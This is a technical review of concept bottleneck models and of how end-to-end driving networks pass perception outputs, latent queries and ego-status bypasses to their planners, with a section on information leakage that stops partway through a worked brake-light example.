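# Concept Bottlenecks, Information Leakage and the Interface Between Perception and Planning in Driving Networks

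## Concept bottleneck models and end-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes other sensor readings, into a path for a car to follow. Engineers train all the layers together, so what the early layers learn depends on how good the final path is. Many of these networks also produce a readable picture of the scene along the way, with boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, lane lines, or a grid of occupied ground. If a passenger watching this picture on a screen sees a box appear around a pedestrian and then the car brakes, the passenger might conclude that the car braked because the network detected the pedestrian.

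A passenger who sees a box drawn around an object just before the car brakes may be right to conclude that the detection caused the braking. But the network could compute the box and the braking separately from the same camera images, in which case the car would have braked just as hard without the box. The conclusion holds only if the network uses the detection to decide how to brake. Concept bottleneck models are designed to compute their final output from a human-readable intermediate output, and researchers have learned a good deal about how this design can fail.

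### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formulation. The idea is older. Systems for recognising faces and animals worked this way in 2009, before ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. Each training example consists of an input x, such as a knee x-ray; a list c of k concepts, which are human-labelled intermediate quantities such as the presence of a bone spur; and a final label y, such as the severity of the arthritis.

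The model also has two parts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes them as a concept encoder g, which maps the input x to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f, which maps those values to the final prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). The complete model is therefore ŷ = f(g(x)). Since f never receives x, any information the model uses from the x-ray has to pass through the k predicted concept values. An engineer can turn almost any network into such a model by resizing one layer to k neurons and adding a loss, a numerical penalty for error, that trains each neuron to predict its concept. The model needs concept labels only during training.

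Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. L_C is the loss on concepts and L_Y is the loss on the final label, each summed over the training examples.

- Independent training minimises L_C(g(x), c) over g and, separately, L_Y(f(c), y) over f. The label predictor learns from the true concepts and meets predicted ones only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training minimises L_C(g(x), c) over g first. It then holds g fixed and minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) over f, so the label predictor learns from predicted concepts, errors included.
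- Joint training minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) over f and g together, where λ is a positive number that sets how much the concepts count.

As λ shrinks to zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle layer need not mean anything. In both joint and sequential training, the label predictor can adapt to peculiarities of the predicted concept values, and in joint training the encoder can also shape those values to suit the label predictor. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft yes-or-no concepts, which reach f as probabilities, from hard ones, which the model first rounds to yes or no. Soft concepts allow leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information that its true value does not contain.

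### Correcting a concept by hand

The design is attractive because a user can intervene by changing a concept value, keeping the input the same, and rerunning the rest of the model. The intervention changes what the model has predicted about the knee, not the knee itself. It shows whether the model's final prediction would have been different without the bone spur, whether or not bone spurs cause arthritis.

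Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 examples of knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Before any correction, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for a standard network. The researchers then replaced predicted concepts with true ones in a fixed order, and correcting just two of the ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They simulated these corrections with a program that looked up the true values in the dataset, rather than having a radiologist make them. Most of those values came from a single radiologist's reading.

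In that experiment, a joint model with λ set very low, at 0.01, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its middle layer no longer closely matched the named concepts. The independent model performed slightly worse than the others before correction, but best once all ten concepts were replaced with their true values. These results matter for driving because a model's accuracy on the final label and the concepts did not determine how it would respond to a correction.

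The same paper has a second task, naming the species of a bird from a photograph, with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. On this task the bottleneck did reduce accuracy, with the joint model getting 19.9% of the birds wrong and the standard network 17.5%. Interventions were also more awkward, because in the joint and sequential models the label predictor f takes a raw score for each attribute, and a raw score has no obvious "true" value. Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. Another joint model, whose label predictor took probabilities instead, had a higher error of 22.4%, but interventions on it worked better.

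Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) later tested interventions with live users in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They ran two studies with 705 participants, some of whom could switch any of six concepts on or off and watch the model's answer change. In the first study, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. They tended to change the concepts that were wrong, yet they were no more accurate on emails where they had intervened (82%) than on the others (83%). In the second study, people told two species of sparrow apart by visible features, and accuracy was 88% with an intervention and 79% without. About a third of the people who could intervene never did, and those who did may have been more motivated, which would account for some of the gain. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help when the task feels hard and the concepts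 are easy to see. A driving concept such as "pedestrian ahead" would usually be easy to see.

### From camera images to a planned path

The older way to build a self-driving system is a pipeline of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, each with its own objective. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the weakness of this design at the interfaces between modules, since a perception module can detect objects well and still discard information the planner needs. End-to-end training was the response to this problem. The survey also points out that "end-to-end" no longer means "without structure", since many current networks keep an intermediate representation of the scene and train it to support planning.

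A driving network first has to combine several flat camera images into one view of the ground. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this that later driving networks adopted. The network lays a grid over the ground around the car, and each cell holds a vector, or list of numbers. For each cell, it takes a column of points at preset heights, uses the known camera positions to work out where those points fall in each image, and gathers image features from around those spots. It also mixes in the grid from a moment earlier, shifted to account for the car's own motion, which helps it estimate the speed of other vehicles and detect partly hidden objects. Six rounds of this produce the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, in which no single number means "car" or "kerb" by itself.

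The network computes a second set of vectors, the latent queries, from the grid. Each query starts from a learned value and collects information from the grid through attention, which takes a weighted mixture of other vectors. The query comes to represent one road user or map element. A decoder head, a small network, turns it into something a person can read, such as a box with a position, size, heading and speed. Other decoder heads produce lanes or drivable road directly from the grid.

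People supply the training labels. Many come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 street scenes, each 20 seconds long, that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded with six cameras and other sensors and annotated with 3D boxes for 23 classes of object. A matching procedure pairs each predicted box with an annotated one, and the loss measures how far apart they are. The training algorithm then adjusts the decoder head, the query and the grid beneath it to reduce the loss. This trains the query to contain enough information to recover the right box, but does not limit what else it may contain.

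The planner outputs the car's future path. Early networks gave steering and throttle directly. Most now give a trajectory, a short series of waypoints that the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a separate controller turns these into steering and throttle. Some planners output a distribution over possible paths. Most planners learn by imitation, with a loss that grows with the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. Besides the scene, a planner commonly receives a command such as "turn left", and it may also receive the ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained network can rely on ego status and neglect what the cameras show. This could also explain why the passenger's car was braking, since a car that is already slowing can plan to keep slowing even when the cameras show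 no pedestrian.

Researchers test planners in two ways. An open-loop test, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) defines it, replays a recorded drive and measures how closely the plan imitates the expert. A closed-loop test lets the plan move the car, in practice inside a simulator, so the planner's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. Good open-loop scores do not reliably predict good closed-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributed the gap to small compounding errors, recorded traffic that cannot react, and situations missing from the training data.

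### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy and mutual information can be used to measure how closely a concept and a plan are related. The entropy of a variable Z, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. Mutual information, I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W), is the amount by which knowing W reduces that uncertainty. If a pedestrian is ahead in half of all scenes, the label "pedestrian ahead" has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between the label and braking is one bit if the car brakes in exactly those scenes, and zero if it brakes without regard to pedestrians. Mutual information is the same in both directions and doesn't measure causation, so even a full bit shows only that the label and braking occur together across many scenes.

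### Where the two designs match

A driving network with a display looks a good deal like a concept bottleneck model, and the parts line up as follows.

| Concept bottleneck model | Driving network |
|---|---|
| Concept (bone spur) | Decoded output (box around a pedestrian) |
| Concept label from a radiologist | Annotated box |
| Concept encoder | Perception network, from cameras to boxes |
| Label predictor | Planner |
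| Final label (arthritis grade) | Path that a human driver took |

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applied a concept bottleneck to driving scenes to explain why drivers leave larger or smaller gaps to the vehicle ahead. Human raters looked at 50 images from each of two datasets. By majority vote, at least one of the model's top three concepts was correct for 94% of the nuScenes images and 90% of those from the other dataset. These ratings show that the concepts suited the scenes, but concepts with no connection to the output could be rated just as highly. In this model, the architecture guarantees the connection because it computes the output from the concepts.

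Most driving networks lack that guarantee because they differ from concept bottleneck models in what the planner takes as input. The label predictor of Koh and colleagues takes the concept prediction itself, whereas many planners take the vector from which the box is decoded. *BEVCast (2026)* lists the inputs of different planners: a BEV grid, vectors for road users and map elements, or in one case a scene compressed into 16 vectors. The box is decoded on a side branch, so in the simplest version of this design, an engineer could delete the decoder head after training and the boxes would disappear from the screen without changing how the car drives.

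Koh and colleagues included a model of roughly this shape in their comparisons, a multi-task network that predicts the concepts and the final label from shared layers, without using the predicted concepts to predict the label. It had the lowest error of all the models on the bird task, 16.2%, but it was no use for interventions, because editing a predicted concept could not change the label. They also noted that when a small added model reads concepts out of a trained network, it is hard to test whether a concept affects the final prediction, even if the readout is accurate.

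The driving case is less hopeless than that, because the box and the plan may share a single query devoted to one pedestrian, which ties them much more closely than a few shared early layers would. Espinosa Zarlenga's general form of the concept bottleneck model can accommodate this arrangement. Each concept has a vector of m numbers, a scoring function turns the vectors into concept probabilities for people to read, and the label predictor works from the vectors. When m is 1 and the score equals that one number, this is the simple version, in which people read the same value that the label predictor uses. When m is larger, the vector corresponds to the latent query and the scoring function to the decoder head. The label predictor can then use information in the vector beyond the concept, which the display doesn't show.

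*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) reports a scene that bears on the converse of the passenger's inference. The network's planned path stayed reasonable although its tracking output had missed some objects entirely. The paper presents this as a merit, because later stages recovered from an early mistake. It is one selected scene, and the missed objects may not have mattered to the path. If the planner did take account of them, it did so through internal vectors that had produced no box for a passenger to see.

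## What the planner reads: decoded outputs, latent queries and bypasses

UniAD, the network from Hu and colleagues that coped with missed objects, plans from internal vectors rather than from its boxes. In the slides for their paper, they write that its planner "could still attend to 'undetected' regions/objects". To find out whether a box on the screen played any part in a plan, it makes sense to check first which quantities enter the planner.

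Suppose an engineer stops a driving network just after its decoder heads have produced their outputs, deletes the box around a pedestrian, and runs the rest of the network with the camera images and internal vectors unchanged. The planned path can change only if some later part of the network takes that box as input. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) compares several driving networks on this point and counts the choice between passing on compact outputs, such as boxes, and high-dimensional features as one of three main design decisions. Most designs follow one of four arrangements or mix them.

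### The planner reads only decoded outputs

- Cameras → BEV features → latent queries → boxes, lanes or occupancy grid → planner → path

When the planner gets its information about the surroundings only from decoded outputs, a person can inspect all of it. Deleting a pedestrian's box takes the pedestrian out of the planner's input, so a plan that braked for the pedestrian can change. But if the network also produces an occupancy grid, the engineer would have to edit that too, because the grid may still mark the patch of road where the pedestrian stands, and the planner could brake for that.

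Planning from decoded outputs is the driving version of the bottleneck that Koh and colleagues built. Weng and colleagues give as examples P3 and ST-P3, which plan from a predicted occupancy grid, and OccNet, whose planner relies on the final outputs of the perception heads. More recently, Look connected hand-written planners to UniAD's decoded outputs in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). Those planners also take the ego status and a navigation command, neither of which comes from a decoder head.

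Many learned planners do not work this way, and an experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests why. They took an improved version of UniAD, removed the planner's access to the BEV features, and then gave the planner information from one module at a time, either as decoded outputs or as latent queries. The figures below are averages over a three-second plan in open-loop tests on nuScenes.

| What the planner received, besides a command | Collision rate | Distance from the human path |
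|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88% | 4.66 m |
| Boxes from the forecasting module | 0.97% | 1.10 m |
| Queries from the forecasting module | 0.14% | 0.54 m |
| Decoded map | 1.22% | 1.59 m |
| Map queries | 0.20% | 0.58 m |
| Decoded occupancy grid | 1.85% | 3.26 m |
| Occupancy queries | 0.38% | 0.78 m |

The queries did better in every pair. Boxes around other road users do not describe the road, but a query that has gathered information from the whole BEV grid can encode some of the road layout as well as the vehicle. A planner given only map queries had few collisions, even though a map contains no vehicles. Either the map queries carried some information about traffic, or most of the recorded scenes were easy for the planner. Both explanations are plausible, and the results in the table are not enough to distinguish them.

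### The planner reads latent queries

- Cameras → BEV features → latent queries → planner → path
- Latent queries → decoder heads → boxes and lanes

According to Weng and colleagues, the planner in VAD, a 2023 network, takes latent queries from the perception heads. VAD represents the map as lines and polygons instead of a filled-in grid, and it does not use an occupancy grid for planning.

If the engineer deletes only the pedestrian's box, the planner still reads the query the box was decoded from and produces the same path. To remove the pedestrian from the planner's input, she would have to change or delete the query, which would also alter the box.

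The distinction between decoded outputs and latent queries is less clear when a network feeds decoded positions back into its own layers. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does not use a BEV grid and represents each road user by a feature vector and an anchor box with a position, size, heading and velocity. Each layer gathers image features from around the box, updates the vector and refines the box, and the planner receives both the vector and the box. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps SparseDrive's perception network and uses the anchors to mark each query's location for the attention layers that follow. Similarly, the queries in UniAD's forecasting module include each road user's current location and predicted end point, according to Hu and colleagues.

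The effect of editing the box therefore depends on which copy the engineer changes. Editing the copy on the screen does not affect the plan. Editing the anchor that the planner shares gives the planner a new position but leaves the old vector, which still describes the pedestrian at the position the cameras showed. The path might then change, but the planner would be responding to a contradictory input of a kind that was probably absent from its training data.

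### The planner reads BEV features while the heads run in parallel

- Cameras → BEV features → planner → path
- BEV features → decoder heads → boxes, map and occupancy grid

Weng and colleagues designed PARA-Drive this way. Its mapping, forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning modules don't depend on one another. Each has its own queries, which gather information from the same BEV features. The planner's only other input is data about the car itself, such as the navigation command and, optionally, the ego status and past path.

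An engineer can therefore switch off the mapping, forecasting and occupancy heads while the car is driving, which Weng and colleagues present as an advantage. The heads can run at a lower rate, or only when someone wants a display or a safety check. Without them, the network runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Neither editing a decoded output nor deleting the query behind it changes the planned path.

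The heads do matter during training. Training this kind of planner without the occupancy task raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and training it without the forecasting task raised the rate to 0.60%. Leaving out the map task did not increase collisions, but it raised the share of planned points outside the correct lane from 1.20% to 3.03%. Learning to draw boxes and maps evidently put useful information into the BEV features. Yet even if a network drives well because its training included detecting vehicles, a particular box from its detection head may not have caused it to brake on a given occasion.

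Weng and colleagues tested PARA-Drive only in open loop, a limitation that they acknowledge and that *DriveTransformer* (2025) criticizes. *ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) later lists scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the car commits to one four-second path while the other traffic follows the recording. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. PARA-Drive scores 84.0 and UniAD 83.4, so cutting the links between the heads and the planner does not seem to have lowered the score.

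### A later step reads decoded outputs

- Cameras → BEV features and latent queries → planner → draft path → correction → final path
- Latent queries → decoder heads → occupancy grid or forecasts → correction

UniAD in its published form works like this. One of its queries stands for the car itself. That query passes through the tracking and forecasting modules, where it exchanges information with the queries of other road users. The planner adds a vector for the command, lets the result gather information from the BEV features, and turns it into a draft path τ̂. An optimiser then looks for a final path τ that minimises

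f(τ) = λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs · Σ_t D(τ_t, Ô_t)

D(τ_t, Ô_t) = Σ_(x,y) (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−‖τ_t − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²)

Ô_t is the predicted occupancy grid at time t, and the sum in D runs over the occupied cells (x, y) within a set distance of the waypoint τ_t. The first term of f keeps the final path near the draft. The second grows as a waypoint approaches an occupied cell, which pushes the path away. The two weights λ balance the terms, and σ sets how quickly the second term fades with distance. Hu and colleagues explain that the optimiser runs only when the network is in use, so the network never learns to rely on it.

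An edit to the occupancy grid can therefore change the final path but not the draft. If the engineer paints a block of occupied cells beside the draft path, the final path bends away from it. If she erases the cells under a real vehicle, the optimiser stops pushing the path away from them and it falls back towards the draft, but the draft may already go around the vehicle because the queries and BEV features still contain it. Edits for pedestrians may have no effect at all, since Look describes the grid as UniAD's "predicted vehicle occupancy" and the formula does not include pedestrians' boxes.

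Researchers disagree about whether the optimiser reduces collisions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that it lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%. It also raised the rate at which planned paths crossed the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%, because its formula has a term for occupied cells but none for kerbs. Sun and colleagues, using their own collision measure, found that it raised the collision rate from 0.25% to 0.61%. Weng and colleagues also got fewer collisions without it, and saw zigzag paths near groups of objects when it was on. All three groups agree that it moves the plan further from the human one. Li and colleagues therefore report UniAD with the optimiser off, where editing the occupancy grid cannot change the path. Two papers can both report results for "UniAD" even though the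 occupancy grid affects the path in only one of them.

SparseDrive's correction step selects from a set of proposed paths without changing their shape. For each command, the planner proposes several paths, six in the best configuration, and scores each one. The network then compares them with its decoded forecasts for other road users, sets the score of any path that collides with a forecast to zero, and selects the path with the highest remaining score. Editing a forecast can therefore change which path the car follows, but it cannot create a new path or alter the original scores. If an engineer deletes the forecast for a pedestrian, the path the planner originally scored highest gets its score back, and that path may well have avoided the pedestrian already.

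The re-ranking lowered SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08%, while the average distance from the human path stayed at 0.61 metres. That average would probably have changed if the re-ranking had often swapped one path for a very different one, so the decoded forecasts seem to determine the chosen path in only a small share of scenes. In those scenes, though, the forecasts can be used to answer the passenger's question, because a record of the scores before and after the check would show which forecast ruled out which path.

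Later networks such as *SafeDrive* (2026) have kept the idea. SafeDrive predicts how likely each candidate path is to cause a collision, with whom and when, and a second network uses these predictions to choose again. In one example, the path that first scored highest led to a collision, and the second network picked a safe one. The quantity to edit in that design is the predicted collision, which a person can read but which is a different output from the box. PerlAD, by contrast, uses its forecasts of other road users to compute rewards during training, and on the road it simply takes the path and speed with the highest predicted probability.

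### Planners without perception heads

Some planners published in 2026 have no boxes to edit. ForeDrive, for example, has no heads for boxes, maps or occupancy. It takes one front-camera image and the ego status, predicts its own image features one, two, three and four seconds ahead, and plans from the current and predicted features together. Wang and colleagues report a NAVSIM score of 89.9, about six points above UniAD and PARA-Drive.

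*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that trains without boxes, maps or semantic labels. It reaches 94.2 on the same benchmark, NAVSIM, and a driving score of 72.18 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in a simulator. Annotations still indirectly influence the NAVSIM result, because one part of the network learns to rank candidate paths from scores that the benchmark's software computes, which cover collisions and leaving the drivable area. The lead that both new planners have over UniAD shows that a planner can score well without perception heads, but it does not measure how much those heads contribute, because both planners also start from large pretrained image networks.

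GGDriver projects each candidate path into the camera images and reads fine detail only from the image blocks that the path crosses, on average 8.4 of 64. An engineer could display those blocks to see exactly where the fine detail came from. But every candidate also uses a coarse summary of all the cameras, so an object outside the blocks can still affect the plan.

A manufacturer could add a conventional display to such a car by training a decoder head afterwards on the network's frozen features. The decoded boxes might be very accurate, but they would have no more influence on the path than PARA-Drive's.

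### Bypasses

A bypass, or side channel, is a route by which information reaches the planner without passing through the labelled concepts. BEV features are the broadest bypass, and UniAD's planner receives them along with the query for the car itself. The ego status is a much narrower bypass, consisting of only a few numbers, none of which comes from a box or a lane. Leakage differs from a bypass in that the extra information travels inside the concept's own representation.

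SparseDrive has a deliberate bypass. The vector for the car itself starts as an average of the front camera's coarsest image features. Sun and colleagues use these features because they already describe the scene in general terms and may cover obstacles that the detector cannot detect. When the researchers replaced this starting point with random values and also zeroed the car's own anchor box, the collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.11%. PerlAD starts its planning queries from the same front-camera features.

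A bypass can be hard to close completely. UniAD and VAD use the car's motion to build the BEV features, so the ego status can reach the planner even after an engineer removes it from the planner's direct inputs. To keep the true speed out, SparseDrive learns to estimate the car's speed and other motion values from its own features, and it feeds the previous moment's estimate into the planner.

A bypass can be a reasonable design choice. A planner needs the car's speed to produce a path that the car can follow, and front-camera features might help it avoid an object that the annotation classes don't cover. But a second source of information about the road ahead makes the planner's decisions harder to explain, because it is less clear whether a detection led the car to brake.

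### Why an accurate decoder is not enough

An accurate decoder shows only that a latent query contains the decoded information, even when the planner takes the same query as input. For example, the head may recover a pedestrian's position from the query to within a few centimetres while the planner makes no use of that position.

In a simple example, a query has just two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂). The decoder head outputs z₁ as the distance to the pedestrian, which is always correct, and the planner outputs z₂ as how hard to brake. Across thousands of recorded scenes, z₂ tends to be high when z₁ is low, perhaps because people step into the road mostly where traffic is already slow. Although the box and the braking are correlated and come from the same vector, if an engineer changes z₁ and leaves z₂ alone, the box moves and the braking stays the same.

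With longer vectors, the decoder might compute v · z and the planner w · z, where v and w are learned weight vectors. A change Δz in the query then moves the box by v · Δz and the plan by w · Δz. If v and w are at right angles, a change along v moves the box but not the plan. Real heads and planners are not linear, but the same reasoning applies to small changes around any query. Neither the detection loss nor the planning loss requires the planner to take the pedestrian's position from the same part of the query that the decoder head uses.

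Measuring the mutual information between the query and the pedestrian's position would not show whether the planner uses that position, because the calculation does not include the planner's weights. Poor decoding would not show that the position is missing from the query either, since the query may encode it in a form that the decoding head has not learned to extract.

Testing whether the planner uses the information requires changing it and seeing how the plan changes. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 changed whole inputs, which is coarser than changing a single query, and their results shaped much of the later work.

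### Ego status in open-loop tests

Li and colleagues examined how much cameras contributed to planning on nuScenes. They trained Ego-MLP, a small network with no camera input, using only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. Its planned paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human drivers' paths, with a collision rate of 0.37%. VAD, which used six cameras and the ego status, averaged 0.37 metres, with a collision rate of 0.33%. UniAD, with the ego status in its planner and the optimiser off, averaged 0.46 metres, with a collision rate of 0.37%.

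The same study varied where the ego status entered the network. Without it, UniAD's average distance was 1.03 metres. Using it only to build the BEV features reduced this to 0.66, and also giving it to the planner reduced it to 0.46. For VAD the figures were 1.25, 0.72 and 0.37. Supplying these few numbers about the car's own motion in both places more than halved each network's error on this measure.

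The researchers then took the trained VAD and disturbed one input at a time.

| Change to VAD's input | Detection score | Distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Simulated rain | 29.1 | 0.45 m | 0.29% |
| Blank images | 0.0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 45.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

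Blanking the images left nothing to detect but moved the plan only nine centimetres further from the human one. When the speed input was false, the detector worked as well as before but the plan was metres out, so a display in that car would have shown an accurate scene with a badly wrong path.

In the table, the results with blank images are more informative than those with altered speed. Any sensible planner should plan a shorter path when given a lower speed, and setting the speed to zero causes about twice the error of halving it, as expected if the planner simply continues from the speed it receives. With blank images, the collision rate rose by more than half and the rate of crossing the road edge rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the cameras had contributed at least something.

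Much of the effect comes from the recordings. Li and colleagues calculate that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. Weng and colleagues picked 686 harder moments, in which the car was turning or changing lanes. A network given only the ego status and the car's past path had a collision rate of 0.94% in these moments, compared with 0.15% for UniAD and 0.34% for VAD.

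The bypass also affected what a network learned. Li and colleagues built a simple planner that works from BEV features and trained it on human paths alone. Its BEV features were most active ahead of the car without the ego status, but when it was added, training converged very quickly and the activity was concentrated close around the car, often behind it. The researchers took this to mean that the network had learned almost nothing useful from the images. If they are right, removing the ego status from a trained network would not show how well the same design could have used its cameras, because the network had barely learned to use them.

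Sun and colleagues write that, after researchers found the ego-status shortcut, newer benchmarks began to score plans by driving quality instead of closeness to a human path. Their own planner still takes velocity and acceleration as input, as ForeDrive does. The shortcut still lowers error on the older measure. Look found in 2026 that hand-written planners had low errors on nuScenes partly because they start from the car's measured speed and acceleration, and that Ego-MLP still had a lower error than any of them.

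### DriveInsight

*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a closed-loop study by a group at Baidu, comes nearer to the passenger's question because its planner received the scene in two forms at once. The group built a network called DriveInsight for the CARLA simulator. It turns camera images and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into BEV features. The planner receives these features along with a list of structured inputs: the map, obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs, the car's present and past speed, and route directions.

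A driving network would normally have to predict the map and the obstacles. To keep the study simple, the researchers took both from the simulator, so these inputs were always correct. During training, they also masked some inputs at random (dropout) to keep the planner from relying on a shortcut. They then had the trained network drive with one input at a time set to zero. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every collision or traffic violation.

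| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78% |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43% |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% |
| Command | 96.61 | 99.11% |
| Past speed | 93.92 | 99.59% |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% |
| BEV features | 51.66 | 80.82% |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% |
| Detailed route | 20.64 | 29.03% |

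The car drove almost as well as before when the planner did not receive the map or the obstacle list. Removing the BEV features cut its score by nearly half, although the planner still had a perfect map and a perfect list of obstacles. Li and colleagues took the small losses to mean that the map and obstacle inputs are insignificant for the final plan.

That reading goes a little too far. BEV features contain much of what the map and the obstacle list contain, so the planner could lose either one and still have much of that information. Dropout also trained it to drive with inputs missing. The result shows that the planner can do without the obstacle list when it has BEV features, but not whether it uses the list when it has both. The same study suggests that it does, because the planned path responded more strongly to small changes in the obstacle input when there was an obstacle in front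 of the car. Removing the BEV features and the obstacle list together, or making the two disagree, would have been a clearer test.

The traffic-light input behaved quite differently from the obstacle input. Removing it was as harmful as removing the BEV features, presumably because the BEV features are a poor source for the colour of a light. When the researchers changed a green light to red in the planner's input, the car slowed down and stopped before the line. Editing this labelled concept changed the driving even though the network had a very wide bypass, because the bypass did not carry the same information.

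The planner has two navigation inputs, the detailed route and the target point, and the effect of editing them depended on the type of edit. Setting either input to zero ruined the driving, but replacing only one with a different, plausible value hardly changed the car's behaviour. The researchers could redirect the car only by changing both. An engineer who tested only by zeroing would have concluded that each input controls the car, while one who only replaced inputs one at a time would have concluded that neither does.

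DriveInsight's planner drove badly without BEV features, even though its list of obstacles was always correct. This does not show that decoded outputs are inadequate for driving, because the planner had been trained with BEV features, apart from whatever dropout removed. Look later tested planners that never receive BEV features and work from UniAD's imperfect decoded outputs, and some of them drove better than UniAD's own planner.

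## Information leakage: definition, kinds and measurement

Even if every bypass is closed and the planner receives only labelled concepts, the concept values can carry other information. For example, if a network outputs a probability that a vehicle is ahead instead of a yes or no, the planner can learn to treat 0.85 differently from 0.95. Leakage is this extra information, which the concept's true value does not contain. When a planner relies on it, the label on the screen can be correct in every scene and still mislead a passenger about why the car braked.

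### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. They trained models with a single concept in the middle layer, trying each of the ten clinical concepts in turn, and compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. If the middle layer held only the concept, a model should rarely beat the oracle, which has the same concept without errors.

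The jointly trained models had lower errors than the oracle for every concept, ranging from 0.44 to 0.50 grades compared with the oracle's 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model given all ten concept scores had an error of 0.42, so a single score was nearly as useful as all ten. The researchers concluded that the joint model had no real bottleneck, because its one number carried information about the grade as well as the concept.

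In the experiments by Margeloiu and colleagues, the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09 grades, and tied on the tenth. These gaps are small, but most are larger than the variation between training runs. This casts a little doubt on the researchers' view that sequential training avoided the problem. They reasoned that the encoder learns the concept before the grade plays any part in training.

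A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training does leak. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. With the encoder fixed, they trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two scores. The true concept values are useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. In a similar test by Lockhart and colleagues, accuracy was 67% with the raw scores and 50.5% after rounding them to yes or no.

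This happens because the encoder's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Every image in the test lay on the "not a 4" side, but some digits lay farther from the boundary than others, and the label predictor could learn which distances went with odd digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. An image's position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

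Leakage can occur even when the concepts have no meaning. In another experiment, the same researchers divided the space of digit images with random cuts, and each concept recorded which side of a cut an image fell on. With 100 such concepts, a label predictor reached 92% accuracy from the soft scores and 78% from the yes-or-no values. The yes-or-no values were the concepts' true values, so by the definition above only the gap between the two figures comes from leakage. But both figures show that concepts can help predict a label without being meaningful. If a score for "pedestrian ahead" predicts braking well, it may be picking up something about the street that is unrelated to pedestrians.

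A third experiment tested an incomplete list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers and made the label true when at least two were positive. The obvious concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but one jointly trained model had concept labels for only the first two. When those two signs agree, they determine the label. They disagree half the time, and then the label depends on the third sign, so knowing only the first two signs allows at most 75% accuracy. The model was right more than 90% of the time when the concept loss had a low weight. Either of its two concept scores alone was enough to tell an example with a positive third number from one with a negative third number about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

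### A worked example with brake lights

Suppose that "vehicle ahead" and "brake lights lit" are independent and each true half the time, and that the car brakes only if both are true. (Real brake lights require a vehicle, but assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic.) A network outputs the following score for "vehicle ahead".

| Scene | Probability | Score for "vehicle ahead" | Car brakes |
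|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle | 1/2 | 0.05 | No |
| Vehicle, lights off | 1/4 | 0.85 | No |
| Vehicle, lights on | 1/4 | 0.95 | Yes |

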